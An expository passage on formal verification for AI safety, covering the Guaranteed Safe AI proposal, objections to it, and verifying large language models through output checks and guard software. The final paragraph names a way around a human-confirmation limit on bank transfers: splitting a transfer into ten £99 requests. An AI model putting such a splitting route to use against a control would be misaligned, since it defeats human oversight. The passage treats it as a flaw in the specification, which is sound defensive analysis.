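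For certification, the list of properties should come from the safety analysis, before anyone knows which ones the tools can prove. It is then useful to know how many of the required properties the engineers have proved, over how much of the operational design domain, and which hazards remain. Even a list made this way can omit what matters most, as the closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu showed. Degrees of provability can help engineers choose between designs early in a project, but they are a poor basis for approval.

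### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes applying mathematical guarantees to much more powerful AI systems. It describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, which anyone can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper's 17 authors include Joseph Halpern, who had earlier argued for model checking over theorem proving, and Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex.

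The taxiing example has all three components. The world model is the rule s' = s − sign(s) + w with wind w between −1 and 1, the specification is |s| ≤ 1, and the verifier is the search through reachable states. The guarantee is relative to the world model, so it does not cover a gust of 2.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component. Their scale for verifiers runs from no quantitative guarantee, through testing and probabilistic bounds, up to formal proof. Unlike the DEEL notion of degree, this scale ranks how strong a guarantee is, not how many properties it covers. It also lets weaker evidence count without labelling it as proof. An overall grade that averaged the components would still mislead, because a formal proof based on a careless world model may be worth less than a statistical bound based on good data.

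Andrew Dickson set out the main objections later that year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the worst dangers involve systems nobody can model in enough detail. Proving that a new molecule will not harm people, for instance, would require an adequate model of the human body. Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would soon solve these problems. Automated proof has since improved enormously, as Kan and colleagues' results on the Iris library illustrate. This makes the verifier much easier to build, but the proof about the molecule would still require a model of the body.

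Supporters can reply that a world model need not be detailed if it is an over-approximation. The taxiing model ignores almost everything about the weather and is still safe to use while the wind stays within the model's limits. This works less well for the human body, because a model loose enough to include every possible reaction to a molecule would include fatal ones, and the verifier would reject nearly every drug. The proposal is therefore most convincing for engineered systems with well-understood physics, where certification already uses such models.

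### Large general-purpose models

Nobody can currently prove broad safety properties of a large language model from its weights. These models are far larger than any network in the 2026 verification competition. Faster tools alone would not be enough, because "never gives harmful advice" is even harder to define mathematically than "detect pedestrians".

Statistical guarantees do not depend on the size of the model, so engineers can test it on randomly chosen prompts and apply the earlier rule for failure-free tests. The result depends on someone being able to recognise failures reliably. It also gives little assurance against an attacker, who will keep trying unusual prompts until one works.

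Checking what the model produces is more promising, because nobody then has to trust the model. EASA takes a similar view of AI-based tools in approved aviation organisations. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. When a language model writes a proof, the proof assistant's kernel independently checks it, although people still have to review the theorem.

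Engineers can also prove properties of the ordinary software around a model. Suppose a language model can request bank transfers, and a separate program blocks any transfer above £100 unless a person confirms it. A deductive proof can show that no larger transfer goes through without confirmation, whatever the model writes, as long as every request must pass through this program. The proof remains valid if the company replaces the model. But the model could still request ten transfers of £99, because the specification doesn't limit the total.
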